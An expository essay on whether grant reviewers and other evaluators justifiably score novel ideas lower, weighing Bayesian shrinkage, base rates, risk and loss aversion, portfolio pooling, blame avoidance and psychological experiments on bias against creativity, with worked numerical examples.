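If all the options have the same average, spread and noise, shrinkage lowers the high estimates without changing their order, so the curse gives no reason to rank novel ideas lower unless their estimates are noisier. Suppose a funder receives ten familiar proposals and ten novel ones, all truly worth 5, with a noise of 1 for the familiar proposals and 2 for the novel ones. On average, the highest estimate will be about 6.5 among the familiar proposals and about 8.1 among the novel ones. A funder that ranked proposals by their raw estimates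 would usually put a novel one first and then be disappointed by it, so in this case applying no discount would create a bias in favour of novelty.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate before choosing. The shrunken estimate is the average true value of ideas that received the same original estimate, so it is still right on average for whichever idea ranks first. This holds only if the evaluator has the right values for m, t and s.

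### Karnofsky's argument and the replies to it

Karnofsky used the same reasoning against donors who multiply several rough guesses together and treat the result as the expected value of a donation. He compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75, and most people would sensibly choose the second.

The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate dealt with this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, all at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88. This is shrinkage with w = v/(v + 10), where v is the number of real reviews. Choosing ten amounts to assuming that the noise variance of one review is ten times the variance in the beers' true quality. Karnofsky notes that the site gave no formal reason for choosing ten instead of one or 100. He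 believed that the site had once used a larger number, and that lesser-known beers overtook mainstream ones when the site lowered it.

He also applied the formula to claims of enormous benefit. Suppose true values average 0 with a spread of 1, and the noise in an estimate of X has a spread of X. The best estimate is then X/(X² + 1). This is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.01 for a claim of 100, so above 1, a bigger claim lowers the best estimate. A reviewer could use the same argument to defend a low score for a proposal that promises a revolution, but only if the noise grows in proportion to the promise. When the noise is constant, a bigger claim always raises the best estimate.

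Karnofsky's argument does not support a standard deduction for novelty. He criticises people who notice that an estimate seems too optimistic and multiply it by an arbitrary figure such as 10% or 20%. The right adjustment depends on how unreliable the estimate is, how strong the evidence about similar cases is, and how far the estimate is from what that evidence suggests.

Ord agrees with much of this, but points out that it is about how to calculate expected value correctly, not an objection to choosing the option with the highest expected value. It does not depend on a dislike of risk.

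*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply about charities that try to prevent human extinction, mainly disputes Karnofsky's assumptions about the range of true values. In some of his examples, the estimate lies ten standard deviations above the average. The probability density of a normal curve at that point is about 10⁻²² of its peak, so the curve nearly rules out a very high value before anyone looks at the evidence. The reply argues that nobody has good grounds for such confidence.

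A hypothetical device in the reply shows how much depends on rare successes. The device has a 49.99% chance of being worth 0, a 50% chance of being worth 1 and a 0.01% chance of being worth 100, so its expected value is 0.51. An analysis of the device gives the correct value half the time and otherwise gives one of the three values at random. If the analysis gives 100, the odds of that value rise fourfold, but the expected value rises only to 0.54, so the sceptic is right to be unimpressed. If the chance of 100 had been 1%, and the chance of 0 correspondingly lower, the same analysis would have raised the expected value from 1.5 to about 4.4.

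This is a serious problem for a discount on novel ideas. If a few of them are worth hundreds of times the average, an evaluator who fits a normal curve to ordinary cases would dismiss good evidence of a breakthrough as an error. She should still combine the evidence with the base rate, so the general case for shrinkage still holds. But the formula with a single weight w no longer applies, and the correct discount for a very promising idea may be much smaller than the formula gives.

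### Why scores for novel ideas need not spread more

Boudreau and colleagues object that scores for novel proposals should have spread more widely. The objection holds if evaluators report their raw readings, but not if they report estimates already shrunk toward what they expected beforehand.

Suppose many evaluators read the same idea. Their readings differ with a standard deviation of s. Each evaluator reports m + w(x − m), so their scores differ with a standard deviation of w × s. If the spread of true values is 2, then

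- with a noise of 1, w is 0.8 and the scores spread by 0.8;
- with a noise of 2, w is 0.5 and the scores spread by 1;
- with a noise of 4, w is 0.2 and the scores spread by 0.8.

Evaluators who trust their readings less keep their scores closer to the average, so disagreement among evaluators grows with noise only until the noise equals the spread of true values, and then falls. Disagreement is the same at a noise of 4 as at a noise of 1.

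This derivation concerns ideal evaluators, and no experiment has shown that the medical evaluators behaved this way. It shows only that equal disagreement does not refute shrinkage. Boudreau and colleagues also compared the overall spread of scores, across proposals and evaluators together, and shrinkage explains that result less easily. With a spread of true values of 2, the overall spread of shrunken scores would be about 1.8 at a noise of 1 and 0.9 at a noise of 4. If novel proposals were only noisier, their scores should have spread less. The overall spread would stay the same only if their true values also varied more, by roughly enough to offset the noise.

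In other settings, opinions about novel things do vary more, according to the University of Utah's report on a study led by Wayne Johnson, a business scholar there. According to Nautilus, Johnson and Devon Proudfoot of Cornell University looked at business pitches from the television show *Shark Tank*, films at the Sundance festival, abstract art and unusual sandwiches. People who report their impressions without shrinking them would produce this pattern. So would differences in taste, since two people can disagree about a film without either being wrong.

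### Which ideas count as similar

To use a base rate, an evaluator has to decide which ideas belong to the same kind. This is the reference-class problem, and it is harder for an idea without precedent, which has no obvious kind. Karnofsky gives the example of a charity that treats children for worms, which a donor could compare with other deworming charities, health charities, all charities or all spending meant to help others. The averages for these groups may differ, and nobody has reliable figures for any of them.

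The reviewer assessing a proposal that combines two techniques for the first time has a similar choice. She could compare it with other first-time combinations of established techniques, new methods for the same disease, or the applicant's earlier projects. She could also mistakenly use a base rate from the wrong stage of development. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that executives manage more than 3,000 ideas for each commercial success, but that estimate starts from raw ideas, and a proposal that reaches a panel has already been worked out.

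The choice of class matters most when the reading is least reliable. In the noisy case, with w = 0.2, a novel idea that the evaluator reads as an 8 scores 4.0 if its class averages 3, and 5.6 if its class averages 5. With w = 0.8, it scores 7.0 and 7.4. So an evaluator who applies a large discount because novel work is hard to read also makes her score depend heavily on a debatable choice of class.

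The assumed spread in charities' cost-effectiveness matters too. David Barry, another commenter on Karnofsky's essay, took an estimate that some charities could save a life for about $100 and supposed that it came from the most cost-effective 5%. A typical charity would then need about $4,500 to save a life if the middle 95% of charities span four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, but only about $260 if they span one. Barry thought that disagreement about assumptions like this, more than any dispute about the method, explained why two organisations recommended different charities.

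Hierarchical models are a partial solution. The one Smith and Winkler used treats the average for each kind of idea as uncertain and estimates it together with the averages of other kinds, so the estimate for a kind with a short record also uses data from the rest.

Uncertainty about the average also favours novel ideas, because an evaluator who doesn't know how such ideas usually turn out should rely more on her reading of the particular idea. Suppose the average for novel ideas in the noisy example could be higher or lower than 4, with a standard deviation of 2. Its variance adds to the variance of the true values, so the prior variance is 4 + 4 = 8 instead of 4. This raises w from 0.2 to 0.33, and a reading of 8 is then worth 5.3 instead of 4.8.

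Karnofsky argues that people who claim to have almost no prior, and therefore take rough estimates literally, ignore much of what they know. An evaluator who has watched many research projects has some idea of how often they work, even if none of them used the method being evaluated.

### Whether evaluators know and use the base rate

Judging ideas well does not require knowing the base rate. In *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success of New Product Ideas*, Åstebro and Koehler studied forecasts by experts at an assistance programme for inventors and collected the outcomes of 559 ideas. The experts rated each idea on 37 attributes and combined the ratings by intuition. Their forecasts ranked the ideas accurately by probability of reaching the market, even though the evaluation process focused on evidence specific to each case.

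Overstating every idea's chances by the same amount would not change their ranking. But a novelty discount lowers novel ideas relative to conventional ones, so a wrong base rate for either kind can change the ranking. Experience may not correct a wrong base rate, because evaluators seldom learn what would have become of the ideas they rejected.

The medical-school scores also give some reason to doubt that evaluators shrank their estimates as the formula requires. Properly shrunken scores have a variance of w × t². The scores had a standard deviation of 2.6, so if w was about 0.26, the standard deviation of true values, t, would have to be √(2.6²/0.26), or about 5.1 points. This is impossible, because values between 1 and 10 can't have a standard deviation above 4.5. Adjusting for differences in evaluators' severity lowers the figure to about 4, which would still put most proposals near the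 top or bottom of the scale.

The calculation is rough and assumes that evaluators took the scale literally. They may instead have shrunk their estimates and then stretched the scores to use the whole range. If they did not, they mostly reported raw impressions, and a low score for a novel idea would need another explanation. An evaluator who fully trusts her impressions of familiar ideas and shrinks her estimates only for new ones is not applying the formula consistently.

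### Discounting twice

Even a correct discount becomes an error if people apply it more than once. The reply to Karnofsky warns that an estimate may already include the estimator's own scepticism. In the noisy example, a reviewer reads a novel idea as an 8 and correctly reports 4.8. If a programme officer mistakes the 4.8 for a raw reading and shrinks it again, the score drops to 4.16. The officer should adjust the score only as far as her view of the base rate differs from the reviewer's.

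A single reviewer can also count the same risk twice. An NIH reviewer might give a new method a poor score for its approach because such methods often fail, and then give a worse overall score for the same reason. Applicants may also have already toned down their claims, in which case a reviewer who assumes the usual exaggeration will discount them too much.

Averaging a panel's scores can also produce an excessive discount, even if every evaluator calculates correctly, because it in effect counts the base rate once per evaluator. Suppose fourteen evaluators read a familiar idea and a noisy novel one, as in the first two rows of the table, and their readings of each idea average 8. If each evaluator shrinks her own reading, the average scores are 6.5 and 4.8, a penalty of 1.7. But averaging fourteen independent readings before shrinking divides the noise variance by fourteen, which raises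 w to 0.93 for the familiar idea and 0.78 for the novel one. The best estimates are then 7.8 and 7.1, a penalty of 0.7.

A funder could avoid this by asking reviewers for their unadjusted impressions and shrinking the average once. If the reviewers share some of their errors, their average is less reliable than that of fourteen independent reviewers, and the correct penalty in this example is between 0.7 and 1.7.

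## The case for caution about risk, and where it fails

The argument from base rates justifies an average penalty only if novel ideas are worth less on average. Caution about risk might justify a penalty even if novel ideas are worth more on average, because people often accept a lower average return for a more certain result. How reasonable this is depends on who would bear the loss and what other projects they have.

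Suppose a safe project is certain to be worth 5, and a novel one has a 10% chance of being worth 60 and is otherwise worth nothing. The novel project is worth 6 on average. A risk-averse evaluator may still choose the safe one, because each extra unit of value matters less to her than the one before. Economists represent this with a utility function that flattens as value rises, such as the square root. The safe project then has a utility of √5, or about 2.24, and the novel one has an expected utility of 0.1 × √60, or about 0.77. She would be as happy with a guaranteed value of 0.6 as with the novel project, though that is only a tenth of the project's average value.

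A 90% chance of having nothing to show is a good reason to play safe for a young scientist whose next job depends on one project, but a weaker reason for a funder with many projects. A funder should also check whether the 60 already reflects the smaller benefit of, say, a second treatment for the same disease. If it does, taking the square root counts that reduction twice.

### Pooling many projects

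The table compares novel projects that succeed or fail independently with the same number of safe ones.

| Number of projects | Chance that the novel ones are worth less in total | Standard deviation of their total value | Standard deviation of their average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 18 | 18 |
| 10 | 35% | 57 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 32% | 180 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4% | 569 | 0.57 |

With 100 projects in each set, the novel set is worth less than the safe set's total of 500 if eight or fewer novel projects succeed. A funder that applies the square-root function to the total value of its projects would choose the safe set for up to 21 projects and the novel set for 22 or more.

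The economist Paul Samuelson warned against a careless version of this argument in *Risk and Uncertainty: A Fallacy of Large Numbers* (1963). A colleague had refused to bet on a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100, but said he would accept a hundred of these bets. Samuelson proved that someone who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach must also refuse the series. He would refuse the 100th toss whatever had happened before it. That would make the 99th toss the last, so he would refuse it too, and so on back to the first.

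As the table shows, adding projects makes the average more predictable but the total less so. Samuelson's objection doesn't apply to the square-root funder because it becomes less cautious as its portfolio grows. Once its other projects are worth about 54, it would accept even a single novel project. Funding more projects makes no difference to a funder whose caution stays constant. With a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01x), for example, it values each novel project at about 4.6, less than the safe one, whether it funds one or a thousand.

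Sharing the risk would help even this funder. In *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970), Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind showed that when a government spreads a project's gains and losses over many taxpayers, the total cost of bearing the risk shrinks towards zero. If 100 people with the same cautious utility function split one novel project equally, they would together value it at about 5.98, almost its average, and should choose it. The result assumes that the project's returns are unrelated to people's other income and can be divided among them. Money is easier to divide than knowledge, since a patient who needs a new treatment either has it or doesn't.

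A wide spread of possible outcomes is therefore usually a poor reason for a large public funder to mark down a single project. It can even be an advantage if the funder can pick the best of many results.

### Failures that come together

Pooling helps much less when projects fail together. Suppose every novel project relies on the same unproven method, which has a 50% chance of working. Each project has a 20% chance of success if the method works, and they all fail if it doesn't. Each project still has a 10% chance of being worth 60, and the correlation between any two projects is only about 0.11. Yet 1,000 of them would be worth less than 1,000 safe projects about half the time, and adding more would not help. The square-root funder would now choose the safe projects no matter how many projects it funded.

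It can be hard to tell how closely the prospects of different projects are linked. Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers note in *Funding Risky Research* (2021) that projects within a narrow subdiscipline often share risks, so a panel that covers only that subdiscipline may be unable to diversify. Balancing a portfolio could also mean rejecting a good proposal because it resembles others, which may be unfair.

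Shared risk is a reason to limit how many projects depend on one method, but marking down all novel projects is a crude way to do that. A novel project that depends on nothing else in the portfolio adds little to a large funder's overall risk, while ten conventional projects that rely on the same doubtful assumption may add much more.

### Unknown odds

Ambiguity aversion could produce a penalty even in an evaluator who doesn't mind known risks. Suppose nobody knows whether novel projects of a certain kind succeed 5% or 15% of the time, and the two rates seem equally likely. The chance that any one project succeeds is still 10%, so its average value is still 6. But an evaluator who assumes the worst case would value it at 3 and choose the safe project.

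This caution seems to achieve little for a single project. It makes more sense for a funder with many similar projects, because the same unknown rate applies to all of them. The average value of 1,000 such projects will be about 3 or about 9, so the funder has roughly an even chance of doing worse than with safe projects. The unknown odds then act like a shared cause of failure, which gives a risk-averse funder some reason to hold back.

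A first round of 100 projects would also usually be enough for the funder to find out which rate is right. Franzoni and colleagues suggest funding risky research in stages, with more money for projects that meet their early goals. They think this suits work that can start cheaply and make quick progress, but they consider such work the exception in the natural sciences.

There is little direct evidence on how much ambiguity aversion affects research funding. In a study of NIH renewals, Azoulay and Greenblatt found that the penalty on risky grants was larger in more novel areas of research and for novice investigators. Panels probably know least about the odds in these cases, so the result fits ambiguity aversion. The same pattern would appear if panels correctly expected worse results from such grants.

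### Losses measured from the safe option

With loss aversion, the choice depends on where the evaluator starts counting. Measured from zero, neither project can lose anything, and the novel one wins by 6 to 5. But suppose the evaluator treats the safe project's 5 as already hers. The novel project then offers a 10% chance of gaining 55 and a 90% chance of losing 5. If she counts losses double, its score is

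0.1 × 55 − 2 × 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 − 9 = −3.5.

The safe project scores 0, so she chooses it, although the possible outcomes are exactly the same as before.

In this example, the evaluator rejects the novel project if she gives losses more than about 1.22 times the weight of gains. In 1992, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman put the typical weight at 2.25, but more recent reviews give lower figures. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of about 1.96. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, in *A meta-analysis of loss aversion in risky contexts*, reanalysed data from experiments with gambles and found 1.31, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 1.53. At 1.96 the evaluator would clearly reject the novel project, but at 1.31 she would be close to indifferent. Many of these experiments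 involved small sums of the participants' own money, so the figures may not apply to reviewers who award someone else's money.

Loss aversion distorts decisions most when people judge projects one at a time. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique. They are too cautious because they overlook the other gambles they will face, and too optimistic because they overlook the record of similar cases. The two errors can partly cancel out, so a funder that corrected only its reviewers' excessive caution might accept too many inflated proposals.

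Judging projects one at a time can have a very large effect. An evaluator who counts losses double and scores 100 novel projects separately gives each −3.5, or −350 in total. If she instead compares the whole set with 100 safe projects, the novel set comes out 100 ahead on average. Doubling the occasional shortfalls subtracts only about 31, leaving about +69. She now accepts all 100 projects, even though she is as loss averse as before.

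According to Franzoni and colleagues, funding agencies generally review proposals one by one, rank them by score, and fund from the top until the money runs out. The researchers suggest that this makes agencies more averse to risk, but they offer it as a hypothesis, since nobody had directly tested why agencies fund little risky research.

### Students who were paid to take risks

Carson, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2020), in *The Risk of Caution*, tested whether people would take risks when it was clearly in their interest. They asked 191 master's students in business and finance to act as a company's head of research. In each of ten rounds, the students ranked four imaginary projects, each scored from 1 to 5 by seven reviewers. The researchers drew each project's final value at random from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as its scores. They told the students that projects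 whose reviewers disagreed more would tend to have more variable outcomes, both good and bad.

The payments rewarded risk. The top 10% of students in each session won $100 and others in the top 25% won $25, while everyone else got only the $15 fee for taking part. A student who finished last therefore earned as much as one who finished in the middle. When two projects had the same average score, the one with the higher variance gave a better chance of a prize, so even a very risk-averse student should have chosen it.

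Yet students faced with two such projects chose the one with the lower variance 75% of the time. Across all choices, they picked a low-variance project 36% of the time and a high-variance project with the same average 31% of the time. When the researchers displayed the variance next to the scores in a second set of rounds, the gap grew from 5 to 9 percentage points. The quarter of students who chose the most variable projects were three times as likely to win a prize as the quarter who chose the least variable.

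Some students may have misunderstood the rules. When they later built portfolios with a fixed budget, 32% did not spend all of it, though they had no reason to hold any back. But students who did spend it all also avoided variance. Students with work experience in research and development avoided it too, though less strongly. Students who were more willing to take risks in a separate set of imaginary gambles chose more variable projects, which suggests that people bring their personal attitude to risk into decisions for an organisation.

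The portfolio task also tests pooling, since students chose several projects together. They still avoided variance, though students with larger budgets were about half as reluctant. Part of that difference may have arisen simply because students with more to spend could run out of low-variance projects.

This is strong evidence that people can be more cautious than their own interests justify. It does not show that novelty triggers the caution, because the projects consisted only of scores. Ambiguity aversion is also an unlikely explanation, since the students could see from the scores how widely the outcomes would vary.

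### Scientists who liked disagreement

Experienced scientists reacted differently in *Choose Your Moments*, by three of the same researchers. The 313 participants in the main experiment had all received NIH grants. They ranked four projects at a time, each with a real title and abstract and 30 invented reviewer scores. Scientists were 1.8 percentage points more likely to choose a project if the variance of its scores was one standard deviation higher, and 18 points more likely if its average score was one standard deviation higher. They would accept an average score 0.1 points lower on a nine-point scale for an increase of 1 in the variance.

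The preference was stronger for projects close to a scientist's own research and almost disappeared for distant ones. This counts against the idea that experts are especially wary of risk in their own field. But the preference was mild, and using it to rank proposals would change only about 4% to 6% of the projects a funder supports.

The two groups may have read disagreement differently. The researchers had told the students that it meant more variable outcomes. The scientists were not told this and may have taken disagreement as a sign that a proposal was original. Their choices also had no consequences, so they could favour bold projects without risk to themselves. Only about 9% of the scientists the researchers reached completed the study, and those interested in how funding works may have been more likely to take part.

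The scientists were also less tolerant of variable scores when money was short. In a separate experiment, 250 scientists each chose four projects out of ten and then learned that they could fund only three. The project they dropped tended to have more variable scores than the ones they kept. When they could instead add a fifth project, variance made no detectable difference to their choice. A funder might therefore see more caution from the same reviewers after a budget cut.

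### Weaknesses and criticism

Reviewers may also focus on what could go wrong. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, asked 605 experienced grant reviewers to score two short summaries of imaginary NIH proposals. One summary described an outstanding proposal with no weaknesses. The other described a proposal with a risky plan, an inexperienced lead scientist or both. Both summaries described significance and innovation in the same way.

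The riskier proposal got a worse overall score from 65% of reviewers when the risk came from the lead scientist, 79% when it came from the plan and 88% when it came from both. Reviewers' ratings of innovation predicted the overall score less well for the riskier proposals. Gallo and Schmaling conclude that risks influence reviewers more than strengths do, which could put innovative but risky research at a disadvantage.

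The experiment doesn't show risk aversion, however, because the risks were also weaknesses. In one summary, signs of toxicity in the first stage would make the later stages impossible. This lowers the project's average value, so even a reviewer who doesn't dislike risk should give it a lower score. Testing for risk aversion would require a second proposal with a larger possible benefit to make up for its lower chance of success. The comparison between risks and strengths is also uneven, since only the risks differed between the summaries. As Gallo and Schmaling point out, the summaries described the risks in detail but the benefits only vaguely. A questionnaire on openness to experience, which they used to measure tolerance for risk, did not predict the overall scores.

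Critical opinions can also spread through a panel. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in two real grant competitions at an American medical school, with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, most evaluators saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers and could then change their own. Compared with evaluators who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by an average of 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45.

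Part of this gap arises because evaluators who had given very high scores could not see higher ones, and those who had given very low scores could not see lower ones. Evaluators with middling scores, who could see either, lowered their scores by 0.63 points after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones, a difference well within the margin of error. The gap was wider in some versions of the analysis, including one that compared each evaluator's own responses across proposals.

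Evaluators in the second competition also explained their decisions. Those who had seen lower scores wrote more about the proposal itself, often pointing out flaws. Responding more to criticism can be reasonable, because a reviewer who missed a serious flaw has made a definite error. Lane and colleagues did not measure how risky the projects were. They conclude that sharing scores favours conservative projects only if riskier proposals also tend to have more visible weaknesses.

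Low scores do not always carry extra weight. *Choose Your Moments* found that changing one of a project's 30 scores from a 5 to the worst possible score lowered its chances about as much as changing it to the best possible score raised them. Criticism may matter more when it makes a reviewer reconsider her own judgement than when it is one number among many.

### Who gets the blame

Evaluators may be avoiding a risk to themselves. If a reviewer recommends ten of the novel projects from the example, she should expect one success and nine failures. Together the ten are worth 60 on average, compared with 50 for ten safe projects, but she may have to explain the nine failures. If she rejects them, nobody will know which one would have succeeded. If every failure damages her reputation equally, the credit for one success would have to make up for nine failures to keep her reputation from suffering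 overall.

Funding panels that worry about their programme's future support face similar pressure, perhaps more when grants are large. Franzoni and colleagues point out that by demanding preliminary findings, panels in effect require applicants to remove much of the risk before they receive any money.

Katalin Karikó's work on messenger RNA, which later led to COVID-19 vaccines, shows how a missed success could go unnoticed. She applied for more than 20 grants with little success, and the University of Pennsylvania took her off her faculty position in the 1990s. In 2005, she and Drew Weissman published a way to stop the immune system from reacting to synthetic RNA. Two years later, NIH reviewers placed another of her applications in the lower half, so the panel did not discuss it. If she had given up, nobody would have blamed the reviewers for the loss. But Franzoni and colleagues allow that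 the early rejections may have reflected the immune problem, which was still unsolved. One famous success also can't show whether the reviewers were wrong on average, because similar proposals that would have failed go unnoticed.

Some evidence comes from programmes that let staff make awards without outside review, such as the US National Science Foundation's EAGER scheme for early, exploratory research. The Good Science Project, which writes about science funding, cites a 2014 report in *Science* that EAGER was spending only a fifth of what some senior officials thought it should. The apparent reason was the lack of outside review. Staff may have been reluctant to take sole responsibility for a failure, or they may have trusted peer review more than their own judgement. An earlier scheme of the same kind also spent only a small share of the money available, according to a study that Franzoni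 and colleagues cite.

To the extent that evaluators penalize novelty to avoid blame, the penalty protects them and is not a warranted discount for a funder that wants the most valuable research. The funder could change the penalty by changing what it holds evaluators responsible for. Judging them on all their recommendations together would bring their interests closer to the funder's, at least if each evaluator made enough recommendations for luck to even out.

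### Why scientists choose safe projects

Researchers face a related problem when they decide what to work on. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) models a scientist who chooses how risky a project to pursue and how hard to work on it. Other scientists see only the result, so when a project produces nothing, they can't tell whether the scientist took a risk that failed or didn't work hard.

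If the scientific community paid everyone the same, scientists would have no reason to work hard, so it has to reward published results. But that reward also encourages safe projects, which are more likely to produce something to publish. The community could restore the incentive to take risks by giving very large rewards for major discoveries, but scientists' incomes and careers would then depend heavily on luck, which most people dislike.

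In their numerical example, risk r and effort e both run from 0 to 1. A project produces a publishable result with probability e(1 − r), and publishable results have an average value of r. A project's expected value is therefore e × r × (1 − r), which peaks at 0.25 with full effort and a risk of one half. Scientists' utility is the square root of their reward minus 0.1e² for the effort they put in. If the community could observe effort, it would give everyone who worked fully a flat reward of 0.25, and scientists would take the most productive level of risk. When it can't, the reward scheme that scientists like best leads to less effort and less risk, and the expected value falls by nearly a fifth, to about 0.203.

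Gross and Bergstrom prove that scientists take too little risk when effort affects only the chance of a publishable result. When effort also affects the result's value, they find the same pattern in a numerical example but have no general proof. They assume that all scientists are alike and that each attempts only one project. A scientist with several projects could balance a risky one with safer ones, which should make the problem less severe.

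The model is about how researchers choose projects, not how raters score them. It could explain why funders receive few bold proposals even if reviewers judge every proposal correctly, but it gives reviewers no reason to score a novel proposal below a familiar one of equal worth. Removing a novelty penalty from the scores would not change the rewards that make safe projects attractive. Funders add to the pressure to choose safe projects when they require a record of results from earlier grants. Gross and Bergstrom think this requirement may be a reasonable compromise, because the community can check only results.

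## The case that evaluators misjudge novel work

Base rates and caution can justify a low score only if the evaluator has understood the idea. If evaluators tend to misread novel ideas as worse than they are, the lower scores are errors, even if the evaluators' attitude to risk is sensible. Psychologists have looked for such errors by testing whether ratings change for reasons unrelated to the idea and whether people overlook its merits. Others have studied how people interpret one another's opinions about new ideas.

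### Uncertainty and attitudes to creativity

Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010), in *The Bias Against Creativity*, proposed that people who feel uncertain come to dislike creativity without admitting it, and perhaps without knowing it. In their first experiment, they made 28 of the 73 participants uncertain by telling them they might win extra pay in a random lottery, and offered the other 45 no extra money.

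Everyone then took an Implicit Association Test, which uses how fast people sort words to infer what they associate with a concept. In one round, participants pressed one key for words about creativity ("novel") or bad things ("vomit", "poison"), and another for words about practicality ("useful") or good things ("sunshine", "cake"). In another round, creativity shared a key with the good things. Someone slower in that round presumably thinks worse of creativity than of practicality. The score is the difference in average response time between the rounds, divided by the variation in that person's times. A positive score means a bias against creativity, and zero means no preference.

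The uncertain group averaged 0.15 and the other group −0.23. But when the researchers asked participants directly, the groups did not differ, and participants felt about equally positive about creativity and practicality.

In the second experiment, 140 undergraduates wrote essays. Half defended the statement "For every problem, there is only one correct solution". Mueller and colleagues expected that defending it would make them less tolerant of uncertainty. The other half argued that every problem has more than one correct solution. The first group averaged 0.07 on the implicit test and the second −0.16. Both groups then rated the creativity of a running shoe that used nanotechnology to adjust the thickness of its fabric, cooling the foot and reducing blisters. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group gave it 5.06 and the second 5.76.

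The students' ratings were compared with those of 36 other undergraduates, who had given the shoe 5.82 for creativity and similar marks for novelty and practicality. The students who had argued for several solutions rated it about the same as this group did, and the others rated it about three quarters of a point lower. Nobody measured whether such a shoe would work or sell.

Lee, Chang and Choi (2017), in *Why Reject Creative Ideas?*, found a similar pattern among 192 students in South Korea. They induced uncertainty differently, using film clips to cause fear, anger or happiness, on the theory that frightened people feel uncertain while angry and happy people do not. The frightened students averaged 0.08 on the implicit test, the angry ones −0.15 and the happy ones −0.20. Frightened students also gave lower creativity ratings, by about half a standard deviation, to roads that generate electricity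 from footsteps and to a network of self-driving cars.

Anger is unpleasant too, so a bad mood alone does not explain the result. But Lee and colleagues did not check whether the frightened students felt uncertain. They also had no neutral group, so fear may have lowered the ratings or the other two emotions may have raised them.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that low scores are sound inference. A lottery, an essay or a horror film contains no information about a shoe or a road, so base rates can't explain why groups that read the same description rated it differently. But the experiments don't show a novelty penalty, because participants rated only novel ideas, and the same treatment might have lowered their ratings of familiar ones just as much. Participants also rated how creative each idea was, not whether it was worth pursuing.

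The evidence for a hidden dislike of creativity is weaker still. In the essay experiment, students' reported uncertainty about the shoe was almost uncorrelated with their ratings of it (−0.01). Implicit bias accounted for about an eighth of the difference in ratings between the two groups, and about two fifths in the Korean experiment. None of the three groups the researchers expected to be biased scored clearly above zero on its own, though their pooled average was about 0.08, a little over twice its standard error. Uncertainty seems to have removed a preference for creativity, and may have replaced it with a very mild dislike.

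### Missing what is original

Evaluators may also undervalue an idea because they do not notice how new it is. In *Idea evaluation*, Licuanan, Dailey and Mumford (2007) asked 181 undergraduates to play a manager at an advertising agency. The students read emails from six imaginary teams, three planning a campaign for a health club and three planning one for spring break holidays. For each client, one idea was highly original, one average and one unoriginal. The students rated the originality of each idea from 1 to 5.

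A psychologist had written the ideas to be highly original, average or unoriginal, and three other psychologists checked them, giving average ratings of 4.7, 3.3 and 1.2. The researchers set the correct answers at 4.5, 3 and 1.5. The students missed by an average of 1.23 points for the highly original ideas, 0.83 for the average ones and 0.91 for the unoriginal ones. They tended to rate the highly original ideas too low.

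Shrinkage toward an expected score could produce this pattern. Suppose students expect a typical campaign to score 2.5 and weight that expectation equally with their own reading. They will rate a true 4.5 at 3.5 and a true 1.5 at 2, so the error is twice as large for the original idea. Licuanan and colleagues similarly suggest that people may start with low expectations because highly original ideas are rare. Anyone who reasons correctly from noisy impressions will underrate ideas that someone else has picked out for being exceptional, and this is not a bias if their scores are calibrated.

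But the students' errors also depended on what they had to write before rating an idea. When the emails were simple and students first wrote a short report on the idea's originality, their average error on highly original ideas fell to 0.91. It rose to 1.70 when the emails were cluttered and untrained students wrote about the team's overall performance instead. The second group missed something about the idea that a more careful reader could have found. A hasty reader may be right to distrust her impression, but a well-informed evaluator would have had a better one, so at least part of this error is misjudgement.

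The correct answers are open to question. In Licuanan and colleagues' printed example of a highly original campaign, the health club gives a discount to members who bring in someone new. One of the imaginary employees says a similar offer worked on him at his old club. Students may have had good reason to find this campaign unoriginal.

Failing to notice originality harms novel ideas only where evaluators reward originality, as the editors of *Cell* seem to. An evaluator who dislikes novelty would penalise an idea less if she failed to see how novel it was.

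### Underrating usefulness

Misjudging usefulness would matter more to most funders and customers. Hattori, Yamakawa and Miwa (2024), in *Moderating Effect of Novelty Seeking Trait on the Usefulness Undervaluation Bias*, asked 211 people in Japan to rate the novelty and usefulness of 18 stationery products. Participants tended to find a product less useful the more novel they thought it was. The correlation between the products' average novelty and usefulness ratings was −0.69.

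Much of this correlation came from how the researchers chose the products. In each of six categories, such as staplers and notebooks, they used a design contest winner as the novel and useful product, and a product already on sale as the familiar and useful one. They then invented a third that was novel but not very useful. Someone who classified all 18 products exactly as the researchers intended would produce a correlation of −0.5 between novelty and usefulness. The researchers had no independent measure of usefulness, such as sales or tests, so the ratings cannot show whether people underrated the novel products, or by how much.

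Hattori and colleagues also describe an earlier study, by Benedek and colleagues, that comes closer to showing an error. Participants classified ideas as creative (both novel and useful), merely novel or merely useful. When they misclassified a creative idea, they most often called it merely novel. One would expect this if novelty makes usefulness harder to see. But the correct answers came from a norm for what counts as creative, not from anyone's experience of using the ideas.

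Hattori and colleagues raise the obvious objection themselves, that novel things really do tend to be less useful, and suggest that the supposed bias may be a sensible rule of thumb. They also cite research showing that consumers who intended to buy a new product were less likely to do so when it was really new than when it was a small improvement on an existing one. These consumers had apparently been too optimistic about novelty.

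This reply fits less well with the finding that participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about seeking new experiences marked novel products down less. If everyone were drawing the right conclusion from the same description, personality should not matter. But the effect was small. In standardised units, usefulness ratings fell by 0.27 for each unit of novelty among average participants, and by 0.22 among those one standard deviation higher in novelty seeking. The result also does not show which participants judged the products more accurately.

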